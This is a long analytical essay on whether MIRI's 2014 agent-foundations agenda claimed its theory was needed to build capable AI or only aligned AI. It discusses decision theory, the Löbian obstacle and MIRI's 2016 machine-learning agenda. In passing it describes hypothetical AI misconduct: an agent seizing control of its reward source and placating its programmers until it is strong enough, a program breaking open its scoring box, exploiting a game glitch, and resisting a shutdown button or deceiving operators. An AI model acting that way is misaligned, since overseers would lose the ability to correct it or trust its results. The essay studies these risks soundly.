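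Finally, they said they wanted to begin at once because they had identified "unanswered foundational questions relating to the development of general intelligence". They didn't mention alignment here. The phrase, which the revised version kept, doesn't say that anyone must answer the questions before developing general intelligence, but a hurried reader could easily take it that way.

### What changed in the revision, and when

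MIRI (2015) reported on its blog on 2 August that it had rewritten the first and last sections of the paper, and that Springer would publish this version, with minor changes, in an anthology called *The Technological Singularity*. The anthology came out in 2017. The new title, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, dates from the summer of 2016. The changes that matter most for the dispute are small ones:

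| Passage | 2014 text | Revised text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What must come first where lives are at risk | "the theory" | "certain theoretical insights" |
| Why to start now | Researchers can already do useful work | Adds that aligned systems have extra "theoretical prerequisites" |
| How much the research would help people design aligned systems | "drastically easier" | "markedly easier" |
| Foundations for general intelligence | Something "we must" supply | "Our task" |
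| Full explanation of how they chose the topics | Near the end | On the second page |

The most important addition is in the introduction, where Soares and Fallenstein wrote that there are "theoretical prerequisites for designing aligned smarter-than-human systems", which are "over and above what is required to design misaligned systems". This passage distinguishes the two prerequisite claims in almost the same terms.

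Let M be everything that people have to understand to build a misaligned smarter-than-human system, and L everything that they have to understand to build an aligned one. Then the new sentence means that L contains everything in M and something more (M ⊂ L). The capability-prerequisite claim is that the agenda's problems belong to M. The alignment-prerequisite claim is only that they belong to L, which leaves open whether they also belong to M.

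We can't tell from this sentence alone where the agenda's problems belong, but the rest of the revised paper makes it difficult to defend the capability reading by putting some of them in M. Soares and Fallenstein present the topics as useful for aligned systems in particular, which suggests that the topics belong to the part of L outside M. They also kept the sentence about poorly understood heuristics almost unchanged.

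The sentence about prerequisites is in the first section, so it almost certainly dates from the rewriting that MIRI announced in August 2015. That is too late to show what MIRI was claiming in 2014, although the date on MIRI's website makes it look like evidence from that year. The sentence about heuristics is better evidence because it predates the rewriting. But even August 2015 is seven years before the release of ChatGPT, so Soares and Fallenstein did not invent the distinction to excuse themselves after large language models had succeeded without the theory.

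The change from "the theory" to "certain theoretical insights" is in the second section, which the August announcement doesn't mention, so it may belong to a later round of small changes. The new wording weakens the demand considerably, because people might need only a few of the ideas before they could safely go ahead, rather than solutions to all the problems. This change fits another addition, in which Soares and Fallenstein said it was unclear whether anyone could fully solve the problems. The outlook would have been bleak if aligned AI required complete solutions that might not exist. The new wording is also harder to test, because they didn't say which insights they meant.

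They had already softened one sentence in the introduction before the main revision. MIRI's release announcement, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, quotes the introduction as saying that it is "necessary to gain a solid theoretical understanding" of why confidence in an aligned system is justified. A later copy under the original title has "important" instead of "necessary". Both versions are about confidence, so neither supports the capability reading. Still, someone reading the paper in its first weeks would have seen a stronger claim about what alignment requires than someone reading it a year later.

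The March 2015 summary for the Future of Life Institute uses even stronger wording. In it, Soares described the agenda as covering problems that "must be solved" in order to build smarter-than-human systems "that are reliably aligned with human interests". A careless paraphrase that dropped the last seven words would turn this into a claim that the problems must be solved to build capable AI at all. The summary also omits the explanation of "focused" topics, which would have warned readers against that misreading.

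MIRI explained separately that it chose the new title to distinguish the agenda from the machine learning agenda that Taylor and others at MIRI were preparing. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) adds that the title was meant to emphasize that the agenda takes one specific approach to alignment and that "other approaches are possible too". If people could align AI by another approach without first making progress on agent foundations, then the strict form of the alignment-prerequisite claim, (C and A) → T, is false. MIRI may have meant only that other research was worth doing alongside this agenda. Either way, the remark is hard to reconcile with the view that alignment is hopeless without this particular theory.

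### How early readers took it

On the day the paper came out, *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, a notice on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), recommended the paper's discussion section in particular. This was good advice for anyone unsure what the theory was for, because that section of the original version contains the remark about poorly understood heuristics. The only comment under the notice came from someone who had once found talk of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI silly, and was glad that MIRI had begun to write more plainly.

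Others thought the paper lacked substance. Tristan Tager, a graduate student in mathematics whose remarks appear in MIRI's *Assessing our past and potential impact*, called the agenda "vague" and complained that it mostly referred readers to a list of other papers. Tager wanted to know what MIRI could be expected to accomplish and why that would be useful.

MIRI also invited readers to an online discussion, where Soares answered questions. One reader doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed. He thought safety and capability would have to develop together, and said that in his experience even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Soares agreed that a prototype would be valuable, but nobody had one of a generally intelligent system, and he thought it unwise to neglect safety until somebody did.

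Another reader pointed out that engineers building bridges and aircraft knew the basic physics but still needed experiments to deal with complications in materials and airflow. Soares accepted this too, and said that experiments were necessary both before the theory, to find the right questions, and after it. He concentrated on theory because he didn't think existing systems were close enough to general AI for experiments on them to be of much use later.

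A reader of the revised version objected to the choice between formal mathematics and testing plus gut feeling. He asked for a well-designed experiment showing that technology is safer when theory comes first. This is a fair criticism. Soares and Fallenstein offered examples and analogies, and they had noted that application often comes before theory. They didn't discuss how far people could get with methods in between, such as monitoring a system closely or increasing its powers gradually.

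The longest exchange was with a software engineer who favored OpenCog, a project to build general AI by combining many specialized methods. He took the agenda as a list of problems that researchers had to solve to build general AI, and thought it was wrong. He pointed out that the human mind is generally intelligent without a rigorous theory of counterfactuals or explicit starting probabilities for logical statements. He saw no evidence that the brain's mixture of heuristics approximates an underlying ideal. In his view, general intelligence is the process of producing and using heuristics. So almost as soon as the paper appeared, at least one careful reader took it to claim that these problems were prerequisites for capable AI, years before large language models gave anyone a reason to bring up that claim.

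Soares did not defend that claim. He agreed that evolution had produced the brain, and expected that people could invent general intelligence by doing something similar. He worried that people who kept adding heuristics until a system seemed intelligent might succeed, and that the resulting system would be much more likely to have bad goals. An evolved system would probably have a jumble of desires, as people do, but a different jumble from ours.

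But he also said things about capability that he and Fallenstein had kept out of the paper. He thought it unlikely that anyone would hit on the right heuristics and learning methods before they could answer the agenda's questions, at least in theory. He expected shortcuts to general intelligence, just as there were shortcuts to flight that did not involve feathers. He also thought a solution would take more than a larger database of common sense or deeper neural networks.

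These remarks are forecasts, and in the same discussion he admitted that the other route might work. They are still the best evidence from the time that one of the paper's two authors expected understanding to come before capable AI, even though he denied that it had to. The forecasts have not held up well. Companies have since built very capable systems out of neural networks, with much more data and computing power and better training methods, without answering the agenda's questions.

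## The supporting papers and the 2016 machine-learning agenda

Even if people could build capable AI without the whole theory, they might still need one part of it. Perhaps a machine can get by with a poor decision theory, but nobody can make it very intelligent without understanding logical uncertainty. The agenda's general statements don't rule this out, so we have to look at each problem separately. Soares and Fallenstein gave each of the four problems of highly reliable agent design about a page in the overview paper, and MIRI published a longer supporting paper on each at about the same time.

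### Realistic world-models

MIRI wanted to do for machines inside the world what Solomonoff had done for an observer outside it, which was to state exactly what problem the learner has to solve. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, wrote Solomonoff's problem as a score. An agent A does well if it gets a high value of

SI(A) = Σ<sub>M</sub> 2<sup>−⟨M⟩</sup> · S<sub>M</sub>(A)

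The sum runs over every program M that might be producing the agent's observations. ⟨M⟩ is the length of M in bits, and S<sub>M</sub>(A) is higher when A predicts M's output better. The formula defines which worlds are possible, what it means to predict one well, and how much weight each one gets.

Nobody has a formula like this for a machine that is part of the world it is learning about. The sum should include only worlds that contain the machine, but researchers can't yet define what it means for a world to contain an algorithm. They would also have to decide whether to give the machine credit for building better sensors or making the world easier to predict.

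Soares showed why it doesn't work to have the learner consider only worlds small enough for it to simulate. Suppose it considers only programs that take at most t steps per turn. It has to run all of them, so it takes more than t steps itself, and so does any world that contains it. The real world is therefore not among the programs it considers, and the learner would "assign zero probability to its own existence".

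The computer scientist Marcus Hutter had extended Solomonoff's problem to agents that act. His ideal agent, AIXI, picks the actions it expects to bring the most reward. Soares described a game that doesn't fit this framework. An agent faces a box of ten prizes and can either take one or crack the box open and take them all. Cracking it requires a very long computation, which heats up the agent, and the box destroys the prizes if it detects too much heat. In Hutter's framework an agent affects the world only through the actions it outputs, so the framework can't represent the heat from the agent's computation.

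That game tests competence, since an agent that can't account for its own heat will lose prizes. But Soares and Fallenstein were more worried about an agent that is very good at getting the wrong thing. An agent scored on the rewards it observes can do best by seizing control of whatever delivers the observations. Punishing it for trying only gives it a reason to placate its programmers until it is strong enough to succeed. They wrote that agents built to solve the wrong problem "may well be capable of attaining superintelligence", but that people would probably be unable to align them. In terms of the two prerequisite claims, such an agent would be capable (C) but not trustworthy (not A), and its builders would not have solved the problem of world-models first (not T).

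Soares did write one sentence that suggests the opposite. He said that a general AI "must be able to learn about the environment which computes it". But this is a requirement on the machine, not on its designers. A network that learns from many descriptions of overheating computers might handle the box of prizes well even if nobody had a formula for what it was doing. At the end of the introduction, Soares said people needed the theory to construct "highly reliable" smarter-than-human systems.

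Soares also wrote that if Hutter's framework had captured the real problem, the whole problem of general intelligence would have come down to approximating AIXI. Approximating an ideal would be one way to build general AI, but there could be others, so his claim doesn't imply that the right framework is a prerequisite. He noted that researchers had already got interesting results from approximations of AIXI, despite its flaws.

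### Decision theory

Soares and Fallenstein (2015) stated the alignment-prerequisite claim most directly in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, where they described the study of decision theory as "necessary for aligning smarter-than-human artificial systems ...". In the overview paper, they had said only that research like this would make alignment easier.

They illustrated what can go wrong with several stories about blackmail. In one, an AI system has made a fortune on the stock market, and an honest researcher can predict exactly what it will do by reading its code. The researcher writes a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays $100 million within a day, and will release it only if the system is sure to pay. Once the virus is out, a system using causal decision theory (the standard method, which considers only what an action causes) will pay, because losing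 $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can predict this and so releases the virus. A system that was certain to refuse would never have faced the demand.

Soares and Fallenstein showed that an intelligent system that noticed this weakness would fix only part of it, so people could not leave the whole problem to the machine. If the system sees the threat coming before anyone has copied its code, causal reasoning leads it to rewrite itself so that it will refuse. But if the researcher already has a copy of the original code and will base the prediction on that, the system reasons that nothing it does can affect how the copy would behave. If it expects the copy to pay, it also expects the researcher to release the virus, in which case refusing would lose it $150 million and paying would lose it only $100 million. It therefore has no reason to become a system that refuses.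 On some versions of the calculation, it would even pay up to $49 million to avoid the change.

This argument for working on decision theory early is better than any in the overview paper because it explains why a self-improving machine might keep a bad decision theory. A machine with poor eyesight can tell that better eyesight would help, but by the standard of causal reasoning there is nothing wrong with paying this blackmailer. However, the argument assumes that the machine consistently follows causal reasoning, and a system that picked up a mixture of habits in training might not have this flaw.

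Soares and Fallenstein thought the most promising alternative was updateless decision theory, which chooses a whole policy in advance instead of choosing actions one at a time. It also takes into account that identical programs give identical answers. They described a proof-based version that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and searches for a proof that some policy leads to each one. In the blackmail case, the outcomes are losing nothing, losing $100 million and losing $150 million. The agent can prove that a policy of refusing leads to losing nothing, but not that a policy of paying does, so it refuses.

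No computer could run this procedure in general, because doing so requires knowing which proofs exist. The procedure also fails in odd ways. Suppose a person and the agent each write down a number from 0 to 10, and each receives that many dollars if the numbers add up to 10 or less. Otherwise they get nothing. A person who knows the agent can predict her choice writes down 9. The agent predicts this and writes down 1, so being the better predictor leaves it with less money.

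The agent in the story is already a very successful investor, even though paying blackmailers looks like a failure of capability because it loses money by the agent's own standards. In the overview paper, Soares and Fallenstein wrote that unsatisfactory methods such as causal reasoning "seem powerful enough to support smarter-than-human intelligent systems". They worried that these systems could keep acting in undesirable ways even if their goals were good. They evidently thought people might be able to build such systems before fully understanding decision theory, because the decision theory paper has a section on what to do in that case. There, as in the overview paper, they considered having the system itself work out a better theory.

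Someone could still quote the same paper's introduction as a capability claim, because Soares and Fallenstein wrote there that people who can't formally state what the best decision is are "probably not ready to construct heuristics" for finding it in practice. "Not ready" could mean that these people would fail, or that they should not yet trust what they built. The first meaning is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, in which Soares and Fallenstein reported that many existing AI systems already used causal decision theory implicitly. People had therefore built heuristics for making decisions without the formal statement. The conclusion is clearer. In it, Soares and Fallenstein wrote that without a formal description of a good decision it is very difficult "to justify high confidence in a practical heuristic".

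### Logical uncertainty

A theory of logical uncertainty has to supply sensible starting probabilities and give probabilities that are as consistent as possible with the logical connections between claims. Soares and Fallenstein reported that Hutter and others defined a desirable set of starting probabilities in 2013, but that two other researchers showed no program could even approximate them.

Of the four problems, the capability reading is most plausible for logical uncertainty. In the overview paper, Soares and Fallenstein wrote that almost all the reasoning of a smarter-than-human agent "must be some form of logically uncertain reasoning". They had good grounds, because a machine has to reason this way whenever it works out the consequences of a plan or guesses what a piece of software will do. They had said of world-models and decision theory that a system might become very powerful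 without a good solution, but they did not say this of logical uncertainty. When they revised the paper, they softened a nearby "must" to "may" but kept the "must" quoted here.

Soares and Fallenstein began by noting that almost all practical reasoning involves logical uncertainty. Even a chess program deals with it, because the rules of chess determine whether a position is winning, and the program has to estimate this without working through every possible game. Programmers were writing good chess programs long before 2014, without a satisfactory theory of how to reason under logical uncertainty. This counts against the argument that nobody can build a smarter-than-human system because every such system has to reason under logical uncertainty and nobody has a satisfactory theory of how to do that. The argument again needs the premise that designers can only put into a machine what they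 understand.

This is close to an embodiment claim, but Soares and Fallenstein were describing a kind of reasoning that the system must do, and didn't say that it would do it well. If we also assume that a system can't be very capable while being bad at almost all its reasoning, then any very capable system must handle logical uncertainty fairly well. This modest embodiment claim is probably true, but it doesn't mean that the system's methods would resemble anything in MIRI's theory.

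Soares made roughly this distinction in 2016, in his reply to the reviewers of MIRI's papers. He expected any artificial general intelligence to face problems it could solve only by managing uncertainty "in the face of heavy deductive limitations", meaning it can't work out everything that follows from what it knows. But he thought practical advanced systems would "almost certainly not be logic-based", and said they need not resemble theorem provers any more than people do. MIRI assigned probabilities to logical sentences because mathematicians already had good tools for handling such sentences.

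Soares and Fallenstein concluded that to construct a "highly reliable" smarter-than-human system, people must ensure that its logically uncertain reasoning is "reliable and trustworthy", which requires a better theory. According to the supporting paper's abstract, which appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015) on logical uncertainty, people likewise need the theory to develop tools for constructing "highly reliable artificial reasoners". "Reliable" is ambiguous here, as it is elsewhere in the agenda, but the word "trustworthy" in the overview paper suggests that Soares and Fallenstein meant more than a machine that keeps working.

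A reviewer for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that was deciding whether to fund MIRI, thought that some of this research had more to do with capability than with safety. One of MIRI's results guaranteed that a reasoner would eventually use certain patterns in mathematics. The reviewer commented that this seemed to be about the reasoner's strength, since a system that missed such a pattern could still be safe if it was suitably uncertain about the things it couldn't prove. This is a good objection to the claim that the result helps with alignment, but it doesn't show that anyone needs the result to build a capable system.

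Another reviewer objected that an algorithm that works through all possible proofs would take exponential time. Soares answered that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. The existing ideals of reasoning could not be computed at all, so he considered even an absurdly slow algorithm progress.

MIRI made progress on the theory that year. One of its methods respected logical relationships, for example by never giving incompatible claims probabilities that add up to more than 1. Another learned from patterns, such as how often each digit turns up in pi. To the researchers' surprise, the simplest versions of the two methods were incompatible. They combined the advantages of both in what they called logical induction. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a sentence pays a dollar if the sentence is true. Roughly, the prices are good enough if no trader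 who uses an efficient strategy and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits.

### Vingean reflection and the Löbian obstacle

Soares and Fallenstein thought it likely that people would build a generally intelligent system that then made itself, or a successor, much smarter. The outcome would depend on how well the first system reasoned about those changes. To illustrate, they contrasted a military drone with an artificial general. Engineers might be able to verify that a drone obeys its rules of engagement, but a general running a war would come up with strategies that nobody had thought to check.

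Formal proof is a natural place to start, since engineers already use it for software that must not fail, such as autopilots. It runs into a difficulty called the Löbian obstacle. To see how it arises, let T be a consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write □P for "T proves P". Löb's theorem is:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The sentence □P → P means that if T proves P, then P is true. By the theorem, T can prove this sentence only when it can also prove P, even though anyone who trusts T believes the sentence for every P.

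The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □P → P, and add "P is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged system proves that T does not prove P. Since T proves P exactly when adding "P is false" leads to a contradiction, the enlarged system thereby proves its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent, so T proves P.

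Now imagine an agent that takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. It is thinking about building a successor that is faster and more inventive but follows the same rule and uses the same T. Since it can't check everything a smarter successor would do, it has to reason in general terms, as follows:

1. If the successor takes an action, then T proves that the action is safe.
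2. If T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.
3. So if the successor takes an action, the action is safe.

The agent can prove step 1 by reading the successor's code, but it gets stuck on step 2. Suppose one possible action is cutting off a hospital's electricity. For this action, step 2 has the form □P → P, where P is "cutting off the hospital's electricity is safe". By Löb's theorem, if T proved step 2 for this action, T would also prove P. To use step 2 for every possible action, the agent would have to be able to prove that every possible action is safe, which would make its proofs worthless as a guide to safety. So the agent can't approve a successor that reasons just as it does, even if the successor is safe.

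The agent could get around this by using a stronger system than its successor. If the agent has an extra axiom that whatever T proves is true, it can approve a successor that uses plain T. But that successor's own successor would need a still weaker system, and so on with each generation. An Open Philanthropy reviewer suggested starting with enough axioms to last for any finite number of generations. Soares agreed that this helps in a sense. But MIRI didn't plan to run such agents, so it gained little from making them last longer. MIRI was interested in the obstacle because it showed that the best available models of abstract reasoning couldn't handle a reasoner that reasons about itself.

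The obstacle stops an AI from improving itself only if the AI refuses to act without a proof. An AI willing to rely on good evidence, or on a hunch, can go ahead. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, calls its self-modifying agents "tiling" agents because the pattern of successors repeats. According to the abstract, the trouble comes from formalizing these agents "in the most straightforward way". MIRI's *New report* (2015) on the Vingean reflection paper says that real agents are unlikely to base their behavior entirely on proofs, but defends proofs as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

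Programs that improve themselves without proofs now exist. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, describes coding agents that edit their own code and produce a branching tree of modified versions, with preference given to versions that score well on software engineering benchmarks. The name refers to the Gödel machine, an older design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. Wang and colleagues found that a version's benchmark score doesn't match its potential for further self-improvement, a difficulty unrelated to Löb's theorem.

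The obstacle's implications are less obvious for people who want to certify that an AI improves itself safely. In the example above, a person who believes that T proves only true things can approve the successor at once, because steps 1 to 3 are a good argument. Löb's theorem prevents the agent from making that argument inside T, but a person isn't confined to T. However, people can't approve each of a long series of changes, especially when the systems are smarter than they are. They would have to leave the judgment to the machine, and they would want to know what justifies a machine's trust in its successor when it can't have a proof. If people need to know this before they can trust a self-improving machine, that supports the alignment-prerequisite claim but not the capability-prerequisite claim.

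People can also demand proofs of something narrower. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues for systems that may modify themselves only if each change comes with a proof. This lets people prove things about a system even though it rewrites itself. If the program that checks the proofs never changes, no version has to prove that the next one has good judgment, but the guarantee covers only the properties that someone thought to specify.

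The reviewers doubted that any of this mattered for practical systems. One thought machines that reason with probabilities and judge their own reliability by the same sort of evidence people use would probably not have the problem. Soares mostly agreed, and noted that people trust themselves most of the time. He saw it as MIRI's job to turn that intuition into a theory. But when another reviewer said that real agents would rely on heuristics instead of proofs, Soares answered that if the heuristics approximate something that wouldn't work, "the approximation probably won't work too well either".

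That reply fits the usefulness claim best, since Soares expected the theory to help people design better heuristics for letting a machine reason about itself sensibly. He thought it would be important to know what separates reliable self-reference from the kind that fails. Taken alone, the reply suggests that an AI built without the theory would work badly, but Soares went on to say that there were plenty of good reasons to think the problem might not need solving right now.

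### Corrigibility and value learning

The other two supporting papers assume that the machine is already very capable. One is about corrigibility, which means accepting correction. Researchers had not found a way to give a machine preferences that make it shut down when someone presses a button without also giving it a reason to press the button itself or to prevent anyone from pressing it. The other is about value learning, the problem of getting a machine to learn what people want and then pursue it. Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that a machine could understand its makers' intentions perfectly and not care about them, just as people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't give up contraception.

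### The machine-learning agenda

The second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, grew out of these two topics. Taylor and colleagues asked how to specify good goals for learning systems, and how to keep such systems from doing serious harm when the goals are slightly wrong. They listed eight research areas:

| Research area | What the system should do |
| --- | --- |
| Inductive ambiguity identification | Notice when its training leaves a case undecided, and tell people |
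| Robust human imitation | Imitate people who are doing complex and difficult tasks |
| Informed oversight | Help an overseer judge its performance accurately |
| Generalizable environmental goals | Pursue goals about the world instead of about its own sensory data |
| Conservative concepts | Learn concepts that leave out very unusual examples |
| Impact measures | Achieve its goals with few side effects |
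| Mild optimization | Stop once it has achieved a goal well enough |
| Averting instrumental incentives | Have no default reason to deceive its operators or compete for resources |

The announcement, MIRI's *New paper*, explains two of these with a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty and has to decide whether to cook the cat. A robot that identifies ambiguity would realize it doesn't know whether cats are food, and would ask. One with conservative concepts would assume they aren't.

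Taylor and colleagues were impressed by recent progress in machine learning, including programs that played Atari games well and one that had beaten a champion at Go, but they worried that more capable systems might be less likely to do what their designers wanted. For example, designers might train a program to play a video game by rewarding it for a high score. If the game has a glitch that gives huge scores, a weak program may never find it and will learn to play properly, but a stronger one will find the glitch and stop playing the game that the designers cared about. They also warned that if alignment methods don't keep up with intelligence, large gaps will open between what people can do safely with machine learning and what they can do efficiently. Such gaps can open only if capability doesn't depend on alignment.

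MIRI planned to split its research time about equally between the new agenda and the 2014 one. It said the new agenda was meant to help more if advanced AI was fairly close and "relatively directly descended" from the machine learning of the time, while the 2014 agenda was "more agnostic" about when and how advanced AI would arrive. It would have been strange for MIRI to commit half its time to a scenario where advanced AI came fairly soon from existing machine learning if it believed that nobody could build advanced AI without first solving the 2014 agenda's problems.

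MIRI's chart of how the topics in the two agendas correspond counts against the reply that MIRI expected machine-learning researchers to solve those problems along the way. Three of the four problems of highly reliable agent design (decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection) have no counterpart in the new agenda. The fourth, realistic world-models, has one, but MIRI warned that such matches were sometimes very rough. If these problems were prerequisites for capable AI, they should have been just as urgent in a world where AI was arriving soon, but MIRI left most of them out of the research it thought would help most in that world.

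The plan is good evidence that MIRI didn't consider the theory necessary for capable AI, but weak evidence of how likely MIRI thought this scenario was. An organization can sensibly prepare for something it considers improbable, and Soares had earlier said that getting to general AI would take more than deeper neural networks.

The new agenda also makes it harder to attribute to MIRI the strictest alignment claim, that alignment would be impossible without the theory. If MIRI had believed this, it would have had little reason to look for ways of aligning advanced learning systems without most of the theory. MIRI wrote only that alignment would be "a much more difficult task" without a basic theory of reliable reasoning and decision-making. However, Taylor and colleagues were aiming for extreme guarantees, for example that a system "makes zero significant mistakes" after a certain period.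 They promised only tools that would help people design such systems, so they may still have thought that meeting this standard would eventually require the theory.

In his comments to Open Philanthropy, Soares partly explained why MIRI kept spending half its time on the theory if advanced AI might come from machine learning without it. He guessed that he was more optimistic than Open Philanthropy's advisers about using basic research to change what kind of transformative AI system comes first. This reason for hurrying assumes that some other kind could come first.

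## "MIRI's Approach" (2015) and the rule of solving problems in principle first

The best evidence for the capability reading is in *MIRI's Approach*, a blog post that Soares published on MIRI's website on 27 July 2015, six days before MIRI announced that it had rewritten the 2014 agenda. In it, Soares explained how MIRI chose its problems. MIRI's researchers asked what they would "still be unable to solve, even if the challenge were far simpler", for instance if they had enormous computing power and wanted the AI to do something very simple. They then applied filters much like those in the agenda.

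Soares thought the filters were uncontroversial, unlike his claim that the question would lead researchers to problems whose solutions would make future AI safer and more reliable, whatever its design. He defended the question with the general rule that people who can't say how they would write a program for an arbitrarily large computer probably aren't ready to write a practical version. If the rule applies to general AI, it comes very close to the claim that agent-foundations problems are prerequisites for building capable AI.

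### The Jupiter-sized computer

Soares asked readers to imagine having a computer the size of Jupiter, with access to the internet and to robotic factories and laboratories. He asked how they should program it to make the universe contain as much diamond as possible, if they didn't mind what it took apart to get the carbon.

Soares contrasted this with problems that people could already solve by brute force. Suppose an indestructible box produces pictures and questions about them, and scores the answers. A program could learn how the box works using a limited version of Solomonoff's method that treats every program up to some length as a hypothesis. It would then give the answers that the surviving hypotheses predict will score highest. With enough computing power, it would become very good at answering. The same method would work for a box that produces conversations and questions about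 them. He wrote that, roughly speaking, people could solve any reinforcement learning problem this way.

The box has to be indestructible because otherwise the program would very likely open it and alter it to give full marks every time.

Nobody has an indestructible box that scores diamond. A supervisor could press a reward button whenever the machine seems to be making progress, but Soares doubted that a less intelligent supervisor's rewards could always produce the right behavior in a highly intelligent machine. The machine would have to work out for itself how much diamond there is, in three steps:

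1. Build a model of the world that represents carbon atoms and the bonds between them.
2. Predict how the world would change under each plan it could carry out.
3. Look inside each prediction, estimate how much diamond it contains, and carry out the plan that leads to the most.

The brute-force method fails here because its hypotheses are opaque. Each one is a program that outputs predicted observations, and the machine has no way to find the carbon atoms in it. Even if a programmer labeled the carbon atoms by hand, the labels might stop working once the machine learned more physics. People can still recognize a rock after learning that it consists of atoms, but nobody knew how to turn this ability into an algorithm, even an impractically slow one.

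A machine that could earn a high score from any box would be extremely capable, and according to Soares, people lacked only the computing power to build one. But they didn't know how to make a machine pursue a goal they chose in the world outside the box. That is only part of the alignment problem, since a machine built to make diamond would be pursuing its goal perfectly if it turned the Earth into diamond.

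This is arguably a limit on capability too, at least for jobs that nobody can score. A customer who orders diamonds and gets a machine that presses its own reward button has bought something useless. But people can score many jobs well enough to train a machine on them, such as writing code that passes a set of tests.

### Sentences that point both ways

Soares sometimes described the missing knowledge as something people need for general AI and sometimes as something they need for AI they can trust:

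| Subject | Wording that suggests capability | Wording that suggests trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force | "We couldn't yet create an artificial general intelligence by brute force" | "We could not yet create a beneficial AI system even via brute force" |
| What the research is for | Finding where "core AGI algorithms are missing" | Helping programmers find solutions "that they deeply understand" |
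| Who isn't ready | People without search trees, to write "practical chess programs" | People without probability theory, to program AI for "high-stakes situations" |

A critic can argue from the capability column that people can't create general AI even by brute force, and that people who can't solve a problem by brute force probably aren't ready to solve it in practice. It would follow that people probably aren't ready to create general AI, and won't be until someone has done research like MIRI's. This conclusion is the capability-prerequisite claim, qualified by "probably", and both premises are close to Soares's own words.

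The weak point is the first premise. Soares had a broad method for earning rewards by brute force, and many people would call a machine that could earn any reward a general AI. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which he cited with approval, scores agents on their ability to earn rewards. The premise is true only if "general AI" means a machine that can pursue a goal about the world itself, as the diamond-maker must. The sentence is also in a section whose heading is about *beneficial* AI.

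A footnote is further evidence against the capability reading. Soares divided open problems into those that people could solve in principle but not yet in practice, and those that they couldn't solve even in principle. MIRI worked on the second kind. Most of the field worked on the first, and he called deep learning a "very powerful and exciting tool" for that work. He wrote that problems of the first kind "tend to be important problems for building more capable AI systems", but were a lower priority for alignment. "Tend to" allows for exceptions, but if he was right, MIRI had deliberately chosen to work on something other than the main obstacles to capability.

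He also wrote that neural network researchers "could probably have gotten quite far" without any formal understanding of probability theory. He thought they would have invented half-formed substitutes for many of its ideas, but would have lacked, for example, a way to check whether a system gives some possibility a starting probability of zero and so can never learn that it is real. He expected that designing highly reliable algorithms would have been harder for them. He thought similarly large pieces of AI theory were still missing, so the comparison implies that AI researchers could get quite far without those too. He didn't say whether "quite far" might include general AI.

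The phrase about missing core algorithms reads more like a prerequisite claim. If an algorithm is a core part of general AI and nobody has it, nobody can build general AI yet. MIRI's copy of the post on the forum LessWrong ends with a similar phrase, but there Soares says only that the missing algorithms and insights "will be useful" whatever design the first intelligent machines have. He also claimed usefulness in a footnote, where he suspected that a brute-force method for building multi-level models would be easier to scale down to real computers than Solomonoff's.

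Soares clearly claimed that agent-foundations work is useful, and he argued that building powerful AI without understanding it is dangerous. He opened his argument by saying that much of the risk comes from people building systems they don't fully understand, which they could hardly do if understanding were a prerequisite. But readers who thought he was calling it a prerequisite for capable AI weren't being careless, even though he denied this in 2017.

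MIRI's researchers later described the method in a way that avoids the problem. In a question session on the Effective Altruism Forum (MIRI 2016), Jessica Taylor said that they typically asked how they would achieve some outcome if they had some capability. She used "in principle" to mean solving a problem given, for example, unlimited computing resources or "access to extremely powerful machine learning systems". This method takes the capability for granted. In the same session, Soares said that he and Christiano had an important disagreement about how hard it would be to align AI without a correct, principled understanding of its abstract reasoning. Neither remark suggests that people need the theory to make AI powerful.

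### Poe, Shannon and Deep Blue

Soares illustrated the rule mainly with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay arguing that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, must be a hoax. He reasoned that no mere machine could play chess, because each step in a calculating machine such as Charles Babbage's follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from another. The Turk did have a person hidden inside, but Poe's conclusion about machines in general was wrong.

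Claude Shannon explained in 1950 how a computer could play perfectly. It lists every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on until every line of play ends in a win, a draw or a loss. This is the game tree. The computer then works backward from the endings. If V(s) is the value of position s to the computer, then

- V(s) is the largest value among the positions it can move to, when it is the computer's turn;
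- V(s) is the smallest value among the positions the opponent can move to, when it is the opponent's turn.

The whole tree is far too large for any real computer to build. Soares counted forty-six years from Shannon's paper to Deep Blue, which searched part of the tree and relied on heuristics for the rest. He thought someone who knew only what Poe knew would "probably not be ready to start writing practical chess programs".

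In the original agenda, Soares and Fallenstein had used the analogy twice. Early on, they said that "before designing practical chess algorithms" it is "necessary" to have a description of the problem in terms of trees and backtracking (working back up the tree to try other moves). Near the end, they said it would be "very difficult to design a reliable chess program" without first understanding these tools "or something equivalent". The later wording is weaker because it replaces "necessary" with "very difficult" and allows substitutes. It is also about a reliable program instead of a practical one.

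When Soares and Fallenstein revised the agenda, they made the paper's other claims clearer, but they dropped the passage about a reliable program and kept the one about practical algorithms, which sounds more like a claim about capability. They also kept the claim, shortly after, that without understanding trees it would be hard "to justify confidence in a chess heuristic". This claim is about trust and is much easier to defend.

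Soares had also defended the comparison when the agenda first came out. In the LessWrong discussion *MIRI's technical research agenda*, he called computer chess "a fine analogy" after a reader said how useful a prototype is. He agreed that writing a practical chess program is much easier when you have a computer, but said Shannon's theory was still great progress over what Poe knew.

### Strong chess without search

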